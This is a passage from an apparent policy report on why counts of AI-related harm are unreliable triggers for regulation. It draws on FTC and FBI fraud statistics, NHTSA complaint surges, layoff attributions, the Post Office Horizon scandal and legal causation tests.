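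When the share of failures that people report changes, publicity is often the cause. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found this when Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The agency assumes that each complaint stands for a larger number of unreported failures, and that the ratio normally stays constant. A fatal crash near San Diego in August 2009 led to recalls and hearings in Congress. Complaints about vehicles of every make rose from about 38,000 in 2009 to over 65,000 in 2010. Of the complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas that the agency had received since 2000, 71 percent came after the company announced a recall in October 2009.

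NHTSA explained the surge in complaints by checking when the incidents took place. Over the previous decade, owners had filed 64 percent of complaints within a month of the event. In early 2010 that fell to 42 percent, and about a quarter of the complaints about unintended acceleration concerned incidents more than a year old. Because people were reporting old events, the surge was weak evidence that cars had become more dangerous. A harm trigger that counted complaints by the date they arrived would have treated these old incidents as new ones. The agency had caused a similar jump in complaints in March 2004 by opening an investigation. In the same way, a government that announced it was close to a threshold could prompt enough reports to cross it.

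### Finding an excess against a background

The formula applies only if someone can identify at least some of the cases AI caused. When the same harm also happens without AI and nobody can tell the cases apart, as with the grandparent phone scam, the only evidence left is that there are more cases than expected.

Random variation limits how small an increase in cases anyone can detect. When events happen independently, the yearly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. Suppose other causes produce an average of 10,000 cases a year. The square root is 100, and in about 95 years out of 100 the count will be within 200 of the average. If an AI system added 200 cases, the total could easily be mistaken for that of an ordinary bad year. If the average were one case a year, five or more cases in a year would occur by chance only about once in 270 years, so even a handful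 would stand out.

Underreporting makes the excess harder to see. If victims report only a tenth of all cases, the recorded count is about 1,000 a year and varies by about 32. An excess then has to reach about 63 recorded cases to stand out, which means about 630 actual cases. This is the best case, because the background also shifts with the economy, the seasons and the way officials classify cases.

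How strongly a fixed number of reports suggests a harm depends on how common that harm already is. Drug regulators sometimes treat three reports of the same reaction as a signal worth checking. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, a study of reports to the US drug regulator, traces this rule to work on reactions with very low background risks, such as a severe skin disease affecting about 0.00012 percent of people. The study looked at problems like pathological gambling, which has a background risk of 1.1 percent, so three reports could easily be coincidence.

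A few unusual reports can reveal a fault that a large number of reports does not. In 2007 NHTSA opened an investigation of a new Lexus after only five complaints. Drivers said the car stayed at full power after they released the accelerator, in some cases for several minutes. Many of these reports were unlike any the agency had received before. It traced them to loose floor mats that trapped the pedal, and Toyota recalled the mats. Petitioners cited the many complaints about cars surging at low speed, usually while parking, as evidence of an electronic defect. The agency found no such defect and thought most of those drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Some of the publicized faults were real, and Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 over trapped and sticking pedals (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2011).

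When data are poor, waiting for statistical proof can mean waiting too long. Authier, Galatius and colleagues (2020), in *Of power and despair in cetacean conservation*, simulated surveys of declining whale and dolphin populations. Unless the decline was large, the surveys usually had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a statistically significant decline. They quote a 1990s warning that the vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California, "would probably go extinct first" if conservationists waited for a statistically significant decline. By 2020 fewer than 30 were left. Authier and colleagues add that it would be excessive to blame statistics for the loss.

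### False triggers

A trigger can also fire when the technology has done no harm, partly because coincidences are common when many people use something. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, calculated that if 10 million people were vaccinated, about eight would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks even if the vaccine had nothing to do with it. Similarly, if a tenth of adults use a chatbot in a given week, roughly a tenth of the adults who then suffer an unrelated misfortune will have recently used one.

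Comparing the total with an expected rate should account for coincidence, but the expected rate is often wrong. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on past US vaccination campaigns in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*. For 93 medical outcomes that the vaccines could not plausibly cause, they compared the rate after vaccination with the earlier rate. Depending on the vaccine, the database and the method, the comparison flagged between 20 and 100 percent of these outcomes as safety signals. It missed few real effects, which they simulated by adding cases to the data. When they corrected for the errors they had measured, false alarms fell to the expected level, but the comparison missed more of the real effects.

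People can also notice a pattern first and then look for a cause. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 investigations of communities that feared they had too much cancer. Investigators confirmed an excess for 13 percent of the cancers they examined and found a clear cause in one investigation. Clusters of rare cancers among people with a shared exposure, such as asbestos workers, have been far more informative.

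The risk of false triggers limits how far a government can lower its threshold to make up for missing reports. Suppose officials record $20 billion a year in fraud of all kinds and wrongly label one dollar in every thousand as AI-related, an error of $20 million. That error is tolerable with a threshold of $100 million in recorded AI fraud. But if the government lowers the threshold to $2.5 million to allow for a fortyfold undercount, the error is eight times the threshold and would set off the trigger even if there were no AI fraud. Labelling therefore has to be more accurate when the undercount is larger.

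NHTSA handles missing reports by keeping its first response to complaints small. Its staff read each complaint and may open a preliminary evaluation, which usually takes no more than 120 days. To order a recall that a manufacturer opposes, the agency has to show that a defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk. A legislature could similarly let a small number of recorded harms start an investigation, and make limits on a product depend on what the investigators found. The investigators would need a way to reach victims who had never complained.

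## Underreporting: what fraud statistics show

Fraud is probably the best-measured harm that most victims never report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects complaints in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network, both directly from the public and from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI, state attorneys general and money-transfer companies. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses totaling $15.9 billion, as the FTC told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

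The FTC believes actual fraud losses are several times larger than reported losses. It estimated that Americans of all ages may have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Its October 2026 report to Congress covers people aged 60 and over, who reported losing about $3 billion in 2025. The FTC estimated their actual losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*; Inland News Today, 2026, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*). Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, gives the lower end as $13.5 billion. These totals cover fraud of every kind, with or without AI.

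### How the FTC estimates the missing losses

The FTC estimates total fraud losses by dividing reported losses by the share of losses it thinks victims report, which is hard to determine. If victims report $2 of every $100 they lose, each reported dollar represents $50 in losses.

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) takes its reporting rates from a 2020 study by Devesh Raval, an economist at the agency. Raval searched Sentinel for the customers named in the records of nine companies that the FTC had pursued for fraud. He found that 2.0 percent of customers had reported their loss in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 percent in cases where it was over $1,000. This method is better than asking people because it doesn't depend on their memory or candour. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

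That gap matters because the 13 percent of people reporting a loss in 2024 who had lost $10,000 or more accounted for 93 percent of the money reported lost. The FTC therefore made two estimates. For the upper one, it assumed that victims report 6.7 percent of these large losses, the same share as for losses of a few thousand dollars. For the lower one, it assumed that they report all of them. The results for 2024, for all ages, were as follows.

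| Size of loss | Reported | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

The two estimates differ only in how they treat large losses. Multiplying those losses by 15 (1 divided by 0.067) adds about $165 billion.

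The gap between the FTC's lower and upper estimates is proportionally wider for people aged 60 and over, because large losses make up more of their total. The upper estimate for this group was eight times the lower one in 2024 and nine times in 2025. With these reporting rates, the ratio can approach but not exceed 15. Since large losses have been growing fastest, the FTC's estimate becomes less certain as the fraud gets worse.

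Neither end of the range is believable. The lower estimate is correct only if everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. The upper estimate is correct only if a person who lost $300,000 was no more likely to report it than a person who lost $2,000. If victims reported half of the large losses, the 2024 total would be about $43 billion, and if they reported a quarter, about $67 billion. The FTC says that nobody understands the underreporting of large losses well.

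Some of the difference between reported and estimated losses comes from how the FTC counts reports, not from victims who never reported. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, but percentages in the FTC report imply that its estimate for them starts from about $5.3 billion. The $2.4 billion includes only reports that give an age, and fewer than half do. It also excludes complaints passed on by the FBI, which records age ranges differently. For its estimates, the FTC added the FBI complaints back and assumed that people who didn't give their age were as old, on average, as people with similar losses who did.

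### What victims tell interviewers

Surveys can reach people who never complained. The FTC cites Keith Anderson's 2021 study *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, which analysed several surveys the agency had sponsored. Only 4.8 percent of the victims in those surveys said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Most victims told nobody except family and friends.

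Anderson's figure mainly describes small frauds. In the 2017 survey, half of the victims who gave a dollar loss had lost $100 or less, and three-quarters had lost $250 or less. Many people would not fill in a government form to report a $100 loss.

Surveys measure large fraud losses imprecisely because few people suffer them. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 2,500 loses $100,000 or more to fraud in a year. A survey of 10,000 adults would include about four of them, but could easily include two or six. Because those few people account for most of the money lost, chance alone could throw off the survey's estimate of total losses by half.

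In 2017, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics asked about fraud in a supplement to its regular survey of crime victims. About 14 percent of financial fraud victims had reported the fraud to law enforcement, according to *The Scam Economy* (2026) by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The federation describes that survey as the most recent nationally representative measure, so the best US figure is nine years old.

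More recent data come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Its interviewers visit a random sample of private households and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they suffered in the previous 12 months, whether or not they told the police. The survey has covered fraud since October 2015, and its recent estimates are roughly four million frauds a year. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the results, has found that fewer than one fraud in seven reached the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting centre at the time. The sample excludes people in care homes.

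The reporting rates in these studies range from 2 to 14 percent, partly because each study counted something different. Telling the local police counts as reporting in the US Justice Department's survey, but doesn't necessarily put a case in the FTC's database. The studies also differ in who counts as a victim. The surveys mostly count people who realised they had been defrauded, whereas Raval's company records include customers who may never have realised it. His rates could therefore be lower than the surveys' even if everyone who noticed a fraud was equally likely to report it.

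### The FBI total and the 7.1 multiplier

The FBI's IC3 recorded $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, about $5 billion more than the FTC, but the two agencies count different things. IC3 takes complaints about internet crime, including ransomware and data breaches, from both businesses and individuals. About $17.7 billion of its total was online fraud, according to the Consumer Federation of America. That includes $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier and redirect a company's payments. The FTC's database also covers scams that don't involve the internet. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI shares part of its data with the FTC.

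According to AARP, the FBI recorded $7.7 billion in fraud losses reported by people aged 60 and over in 2025. The FTC recorded about $3 billion for the same age group and year. The FBI's total is about two and a half times the FTC's, and neither includes unreported losses.

In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the agencies develop a government-wide estimate and a definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations, and the FTC neither agreed nor disagreed.

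The Consumer Federation of America estimated true losses from the FBI data by assuming that 14 percent of victims report. True losses would then be 1/0.14, or about 7.1, times reported losses, which gives $148.2 billion for 2025. The federation calls this the most accurate available estimate of underreporting, and a conservative one, because some studies find reporting rates of 4 or 5 percent, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25.

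The 14 percent is a share of victims, but the federation applies it to dollars. Suppose 90 fraud victims lose $100 each and 10 lose $10,000 each, for a total of $109,000. If nine of those who lost $100 and five of those who lost $10,000 report, 14 percent of victims have come forward, and their losses come to $50,900. The true total is then only a little over twice the reported one. The federation's multiplier is right only if people who lose a lot are no more likely to report than people who lose a little, and in Raval's cases they were about three times as likely.

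In another respect, the multiplier is probably too low. The 14 percent includes people who reported a fraud only to the local police, but the FBI's total includes a loss only if someone filed a complaint with IC3, so the share of victims who reach IC3 is probably below 14 percent. The federation also applies 7.1 to business email compromise, although a survey of individuals is weak evidence of how often companies report. Its $6.3 billion estimate of AI-related losses, which is the FBI's figure multiplied by 7.1, makes no allowance for victims who reported a scam without knowing that it involved AI.

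The FTC's method offers a rough check on the 7.1 multiplier. Multiplying the $12.8 billion that consumers reported to the FTC in 2024 by 7.1 gives about $91 billion. The FTC's calculation produces the same total if victims report about one-sixth of losses of $10,000 or more. That rate is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it. A multiplier of 20 to 25 looks too high for dollar losses, since even the FTC's upper estimate is only about 15 times the reported total. So 7.1 may be close to the truth, but the survey behind it is weak evidence for it.

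### Why victims stay silent

The best-supported explanations for underreporting are small losses and the nuisance of complaining. Small losses aren't worth the trouble of reporting, which would explain much of the difference between Raval's 2.0 and 6.7 percent. A 2024 study by Grosz and Raval, which the FTC cites, found that reports rose substantially when the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, and that the increase was largest among older adults. The old form had put off some victims who were willing to report.

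Victims may also not report fraud because they assume the money is gone, and they are probably right. In 2025 the FTC referred 680 reports of high losses to an FBI team that tries to stop stolen money before it disappears. The team was able to act on 200 of them, and banks froze a little over $10.8 million, according to Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*. Older people alone reported losing almost 300 times that amount.

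People usually attribute underreporting to shame, which is harder to measure. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes Simon, who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and asked the reporters not to print his full name because he was too ashamed to tell most of his family. If shame grows with the size of the loss, the reporting rate might level off or even fall among the people who lost most, and actual losses could then exceed the FTC's upper estimate. Fortune also mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year in losses for Americans of all ages.

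Criminals also encourage victims to stay silent. Novak describes a Michigan woman in her 70s who lost $175,000 to someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers told her to hide the payments from her family, and one of her children eventually complained to the FTC. Almazora writes that callers in impostor scams sometimes coach victims on what to say to bank staff. Some criminals pose as FTC officials, and someone who has just sent $75,000 to a fake FTC agent has little reason to trust the real agency's website.

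Relatives report some of the worst cases. According to the FTC, someone other than the victim filed about 16 percent of the 2024 fraud reports involving people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the age group as a whole. A victim who lives alone may have no one to notice the loss.

### More fraud, or more reports

Losses reported by people aged 60 and over grew from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025. The increase could have come from more people losing money, larger losses per person, or a greater willingness to report.

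The total older people reported losing to fraud grew mostly because individual losses got larger. The number who reported losing money rose nearly 80 percent, from about 69,000 in 2020 to about 123,000 in 2025, while the average reported loss almost tripled, from roughly $8,700 to $24,000. Between 2020 and 2024, reports of losses under $10,000 rose by 39 percent, those between $10,000 and $100,000 by 183 percent, and those over $100,000 by 351 percent. By 2025, losses over $100,000 made up 6 percent of older people's loss reports and 70 percent of the money they reported losing, as Almazora notes.

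These figures cover only reported losses, so a change in who reports could affect them. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites consumer watchdogs who have seen people become more willing to admit that they lost money. Growth rates also differ widely between complaint databases. Fraud complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders, rose by 181 percent in 2025, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *The Rise of Fraud Scams and Abuse Targeting Vulnerable Americans* (2026). That year, complaints to the FBI rose by 17 percent and fraud reports to the FTC by about 15 percent. Much of that gap probably comes from where people complain or how each agency classifies complaints, rather than from fraud itself.

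Better reporting could explain most of the growth in reports of small losses, since an easier website and more news coverage might produce an increase of about 39 percent in four years. It is a much less convincing explanation for the largest losses. Reports of losses over $100,000 rose sixfold in five years, from 1,136 to 6,769. If the number of such losses had stayed the same, victims would have to be six times as likely to report them as in 2020. Nobody has described a change in behaviour that large, so most of the increase is probably real.

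The FTC's estimates can't distinguish a rise in fraud from a rise in reporting, because they assume that reporting rates stay fixed. A survey that asks the same questions every year avoids this problem, because it also reaches people who never complained. England and Wales have such a survey, but the United States would need to repeat its 2017 survey, preferably with a larger sample of people who had lost large sums.

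### What a trigger would have done

Suppose Congress had passed a harm trigger before 2020 that required new rules once annual fraud losses among people aged 60 and older reached $10 billion. The date the trigger fired would depend on which measure of losses the law used.

| Annual losses, people aged 60 and over | 2024 | 2025 | Year a $10 billion trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FTC | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion | about 2031, if losses keep growing by 25% a year |
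| Reported to the FBI | $4.8 billion | $7.7 billion | 2026, if losses grow by 30% or more |
| FTC lower estimate | $10.1 billion | $13.3 billion | 2024 |
| FBI figure times 7.1 | $34 billion | $55 billion | 2024 or earlier |
| FTC upper estimate | $81.5 billion | $119.5 billion | 2021 or earlier |

The last date comes from dividing the $1.0 billion that older people reported losing in 2021 by the FTC's 6.7 percent, which gives about $15 billion. The possible dates therefore span at least a decade, although every row concerns the same frauds against the same people. The FTC's own two estimates differ by a factor of nine, or a little over three doublings. Reported losses have doubled about every two years, so by the delay formula, choosing one estimate over the other moves the date by nearly seven years.

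A law triggered by the reported figure would be hard to challenge in court because anyone can check the total, but it would take effect later than one triggered by an estimate. The timing of a law based on an estimate would depend heavily on an assumption about people who lost $10,000 or more, and an official could move the date by years by changing that assumption. Companies facing new rules would reasonably attack it.

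Congress could have tied the trigger to growth in reported losses instead of choosing a level. A rule that required action when reported losses doubled within two years would have applied in 2022, when older people reported losing $1.6 billion, up from $600 million in 2020. But more complete reporting could also have triggered it.

A fairly small study could narrow the gap between the FTC's lower estimate and its upper one, which is nine times as large. The gap comes from an assumption, which the FTC or the FBI could replace with a measured rate by repeating Raval's matching with the victims named in several large investment-fraud prosecutions.

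## Misattribution: harm recorded under another cause

Even when victims file complaints, misattribution can distort the count of AI harm. It lowers the count when harm caused by AI is recorded under another cause, and raises it when people blame AI for things it didn't do. A total can contain both errors, and nobody can tell from it alone which is larger.

### The FBI's first AI category

The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints as "AI Related" for 2025, or 2.2 percent of the year's complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3 percent of the total. The label applies to any complaint in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts add it to a crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud, to mark the tool involved. The definition does not require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI.

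The label therefore depends mostly on what victims write. If a man loses money to a fake broker and writes only that the broker was charming, his complaint doesn't get the label, even if a chatbot wrote every message. A complaint about a website offering an "AI trading robot" does get it, even if the robot never existed and a person wrote everything.

The share of complaints that mention AI varies widely by type of crime.

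| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The two crimes at the bottom of the table rely largely on written messages, which chatbots produce well. The FBI warns that criminals can use chatbots to write convincing emails that appear to come from a company's chief executive. In investment scams, victims may see a fake video of a celebrity, or the sales pitch may be about AI. The shares probably reflect how visible AI was to victims more than how often criminals used it.

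Complainants aged 17 or under mentioned AI in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.6 percent for those aged 60 and over. Younger people may be quicker to recognise AI, but the gap may also reflect the different crimes they suffer, chiefly extortion.

Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI bases its warning that victims often miss AI's role on this gap. The warning is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the numbers would be the same if criminals had used AI in only 7 percent of investment fraud by value.

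The FBI runs an operation to warn people who appear to be sending money to cryptocurrency scammers, and it provides better evidence of what victims don't notice. In 2025 agents contacted 3,780 victims, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being scammed, according to PPC Land. Someone who still trusts a scammer posing as a broker can't report how the messages were produced.

### What a victim can see

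A victim who suspects that a scammer used AI has little evidence to go on. A fluent message could come from a chatbot, a good writer or a script that the gang has used for years. An image search can sometimes find the original of a photograph stolen for a dating profile. It finds nothing for a generated face, which has no original, but it also usually finds nothing for a real person who rarely posts pictures. On the phone, poor sound quality hides many of the flaws in a cloned voice.

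The FBI describes clues that job applicants faked their voices in video interviews, such as lips that don't match the speech or a cough that is heard but not seen. These clues disappear as the software improves. The share of cases attributed to AI could therefore fall just as the harm grows, which would further delay regulation that waits for observed harm.

The criminal, or the company whose AI he used, usually has the best evidence. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may have a record of his requests. If he downloaded a model and ran it himself, the only record may be on his computer. Police who seized a gang's computers could learn what software it had used on thousands of victims.

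### Layoffs that companies do or don't blame on AI

Employers know far more about their layoffs than fraud victims know about scammers' software, but they have reasons to exaggerate AI's role to some audiences and play it down to others.

Under the WARN Act (the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act) and similar state laws, US employers must give advance notice of many mass layoffs. In March 2025 New York's labor department added a checkbox to its notice form, for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. In almost a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of them cited AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

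Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 162 employers ticked the box if AI layoffs were as common as public announcements suggested. Companies attributed about 4.5 percent of US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, according to an Oxford Economics report cited by Fortune (2026). If each employer had a 4.5 percent chance of having cut jobs because of AI, and reported it honestly, the chance that none would tick the box is about one in 1,700. But a few large employers may account for most AI layoffs. If only one employer in a hundred had cut jobs because of AI, the chance that none would tick the box is about one in five.

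Law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth suggested several other reasons in The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The state never amended the WARN statute to cover the new question, so employers may not know whether they have to answer it. The department may not have made clear what "automation" means, or whether AI has to be the only reason for a layoff or one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI's role as an obstacle.

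*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had attributed to AI. The count includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason, so it leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling and teams that shrank as people left.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, keeps a similar monthly tally. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's ability to do office work cannot explain a thirtyfold drop in five months. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the tally records employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what caused each cut. It therefore changes when a few big companies make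 announcements, or when executives change how they explain their decisions.

A company may overstate AI's role in a layoff because it makes the layoff sound like progress. In January 2026, Oxford Economics suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was something like past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Blaming AI for such layoffs is called "AI washing". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway and that AI was also displacing some workers, but he didn't know the proportions (Fortune, 2026).

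UPS gave differing accounts of AI's role in one round of layoffs. In early 2024 its chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024).

If Congress had set a harm trigger at 100,000 AI layoffs a year, Challenger's tally would have set it off, since it had reached 112,713 by the end of July 2026. A national version of New York's checkbox would still have shown zero if employers had answered it as they did in New York.

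The trigger would also make employers less likely to report the cause of job cuts honestly, because more would depend on what they said. At present a company can mention AI to investors with few consequences. New York legislators have proposed a bill that would require employers to give workers whose jobs they automate 90 days of continued pay or retraining, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. An employer facing that bill would have good reason to attribute job cuts to weak sales instead of automation.

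### The Post Office Horizon case

For about twenty years, the British Post Office blamed its branch managers for losses that existed only in its computer system. The system, Horizon, was conventional accounting software and did not use AI. The case shows how an organisation can report a harm thousands of times without recording its true cause.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu that calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Most branches were run by self-employed sub-postmasters, whose contracts required them to make good any shortfall. When the till held less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally assumed theft or carelessness. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double on her screen while she followed the helpline's instructions. She remortgaged her house to repay the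 money, and later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people using evidence from Horizon, its accounting software. Other bodies, including the Crown Prosecution Service, brought the total to more than 900. Some sub-postmasters went to prison and many lost their businesses. Official records listed each case as an offence by a dishonest person, so more software faults led to more apparent theft. A regulator looking for harm from accounting software would have found almost none.

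The courts were slow to catch the mistake partly because the law had changed. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless the defence produced evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Many sub-postmasters also recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems, which made each of them think the fault was their own.

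The Horizon errors came to light through people who compared their cases. In 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, helped found a campaign group. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. The firm's interim report in 2013 disclosed that Horizon defects had affected 76 branches, though it had not yet found a system-wide problem. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

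Bates and 554 others then sued. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal records, including its log of known errors, and their computer expert used them to identify bugs that could create false shortfalls. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained such bugs and that remote changes had been possible. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

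The Post Office was the supposed victim of these crimes, and also the investigator and often the prosecutor. An organisation in that position has little reason to suspect its own system. A hospital or bank that used AI could be similarly tempted to record its software's mistake as an error by the employee who approved the output.

### The "but for" test

Courts usually decide what caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In a 1968 English case, a night watchman went to hospital after drinking tea containing arsenic, and the doctor on duty failed to examine him. The watchman died a few hours later. The court found the hospital negligent but not liable, because he would almost certainly have died even with proper treatment.

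Applying the test to AI requires knowing what would have happened without the AI. The grandmother who wired $9,000 might also have believed a caller who used no software. Even a recording that proved the voice was cloned would not show that the cloning caused her to send the money.

Layoffs are also hard to attribute because one decision may have several sufficient causes. Suppose a company hired too many people and also bought software that could do their work, and either would have led it to cut the same 100 jobs. The jobs would have gone even if one of these causes had been absent, so under a strict reading of the test, neither caused the layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the layoff tally, has suggested that companies may be spending the salary money on AI whether or not AI does the work. Where it doesn't, AI replaced none of the workers, but they might have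 kept their jobs without it.

Some laws now depend on whether AI caused a job loss. California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The New York bill on automated jobs would cover jobs lost "in whole or in substantial part" because of the technology. That wording avoids a strict test of causation, but employers would have to judge for themselves what counts as substantial.

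### Causation across a population

The "but for" test can work for a large group even when it can't settle any individual case. In an invented example, family-emergency scams succeed 10,000 times a year. Voice cloning then becomes cheap, nothing else changes, and the number rises to 15,000. About 5,000 of those scams would not have succeeded but for voice cloning, though nobody can say which ones.

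If O is the observed number of cases and B is the number expected without the technology, the share that the technology caused is

(O − B) / O

In this example the share is one-third. If nothing else distinguishes the victims, that is also the probability that cloning caused any given victim's loss. A civil court normally requires a probability above one-half, so on these statistics alone all 15,000 victims would lose their cases, although cloning caused 5,000 of the losses. If the number of scams had risen to 25,000, the share would be 60 percent and every victim could win, including the 10,000 who would have lost their money anyway. The result changes when the technology more than doubles the number of cases.

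Courts don't always accept statistics as proof of what harmed an individual. In 2005 a Scottish judge rejected a claim against a tobacco company by the widow of a smoker who had died of lung cancer. He held that studies of smokers in general could not establish what had caused her husband's cancer.

A regulator doesn't need to determine the cause of each case. If it is confident that voice cloning adds about 5,000 successful scams a year, it can compare that number with a threshold. The comparison doesn't depend on victims knowing the cause or on employers' incentives. However, the increase is net of any cases the technology prevents, so a technology that causes 7,000 cases and prevents 2,000 others raises the count by only 5,000.

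B is hard to estimate because other things change too. Labor economists are trying to estimate it for AI. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated a shortfall of about 19 percent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Goldman's economists found that, outside manufacturing, industries using more AI had weaker payroll growth. In June they estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, a figure that doesn't depend on what any employer said.

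Other researchers read the evidence differently. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that evidence from software engineering is enough to reject the prediction that sufficiently capable AI will cause mass layoffs. The programmer Simon Willison recommended their essay on his blog and also mentioned the checkbox that New York employers left blank (Willison (2026)). The checkbox is the weakest part of the case, since employers had several reasons to leave it blank whether or not AI contributed to the layoffs.

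A survey by the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, is better evidence for the same conclusion, because its researchers asked firms directly about AI and the answers had no legal consequences. Very few firms reported layoffs due to AI, but some said they were hiring fewer people because of it. That would help reconcile the blank checkbox with the Stanford estimate. A graduate who misses out on a job because of AI doesn't appear in a layoff notice and probably never learns the reason.

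Comparisons like these depend on having a group that does not yet use the technology. The Post Office had one while it was rolling out Horizon, because some branches still kept their accounts without it. If it had compared the two groups, a jump in shortfalls wherever Horizon arrived would have been hard to explain by dishonesty. That comparison was no longer possible once every branch had the software.

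## Diffuse harms that produce no reportable event

Diffuse harm may produce no single case that looks serious or provable, whereas a fraud victim who complains to the wrong agency or blames the wrong cause still has an incident to report. Diffuse harm is also often continuous, with no beginning, end or single event that anyone could report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples psychological harm from talking to chatbots, manipulation that accumulates, and the slow erosion of reliable information.

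Better reporting corrects an undercount of harmful events, but a harm that is an ongoing condition may not produce any events to report. The delay formula starts from a number of events, so it doesn't work for such a harm. Other harms do produce events, but each one looks innocent on its own. If everyone a lender turned down filed a complaint, the regulator would have a complete list of refusals, most of them probably justified. The list would not show that the lender refused Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same finances.

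Gomez and colleagues ran ten AI incidents through an eight-step procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The procedure worked well for incidents with a clear start and an identifiable role for AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It failed for ongoing, widespread harms, which either trigger an alert all the time, making the alert meaningless, or never trigger one.

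### Unequal automated decisions

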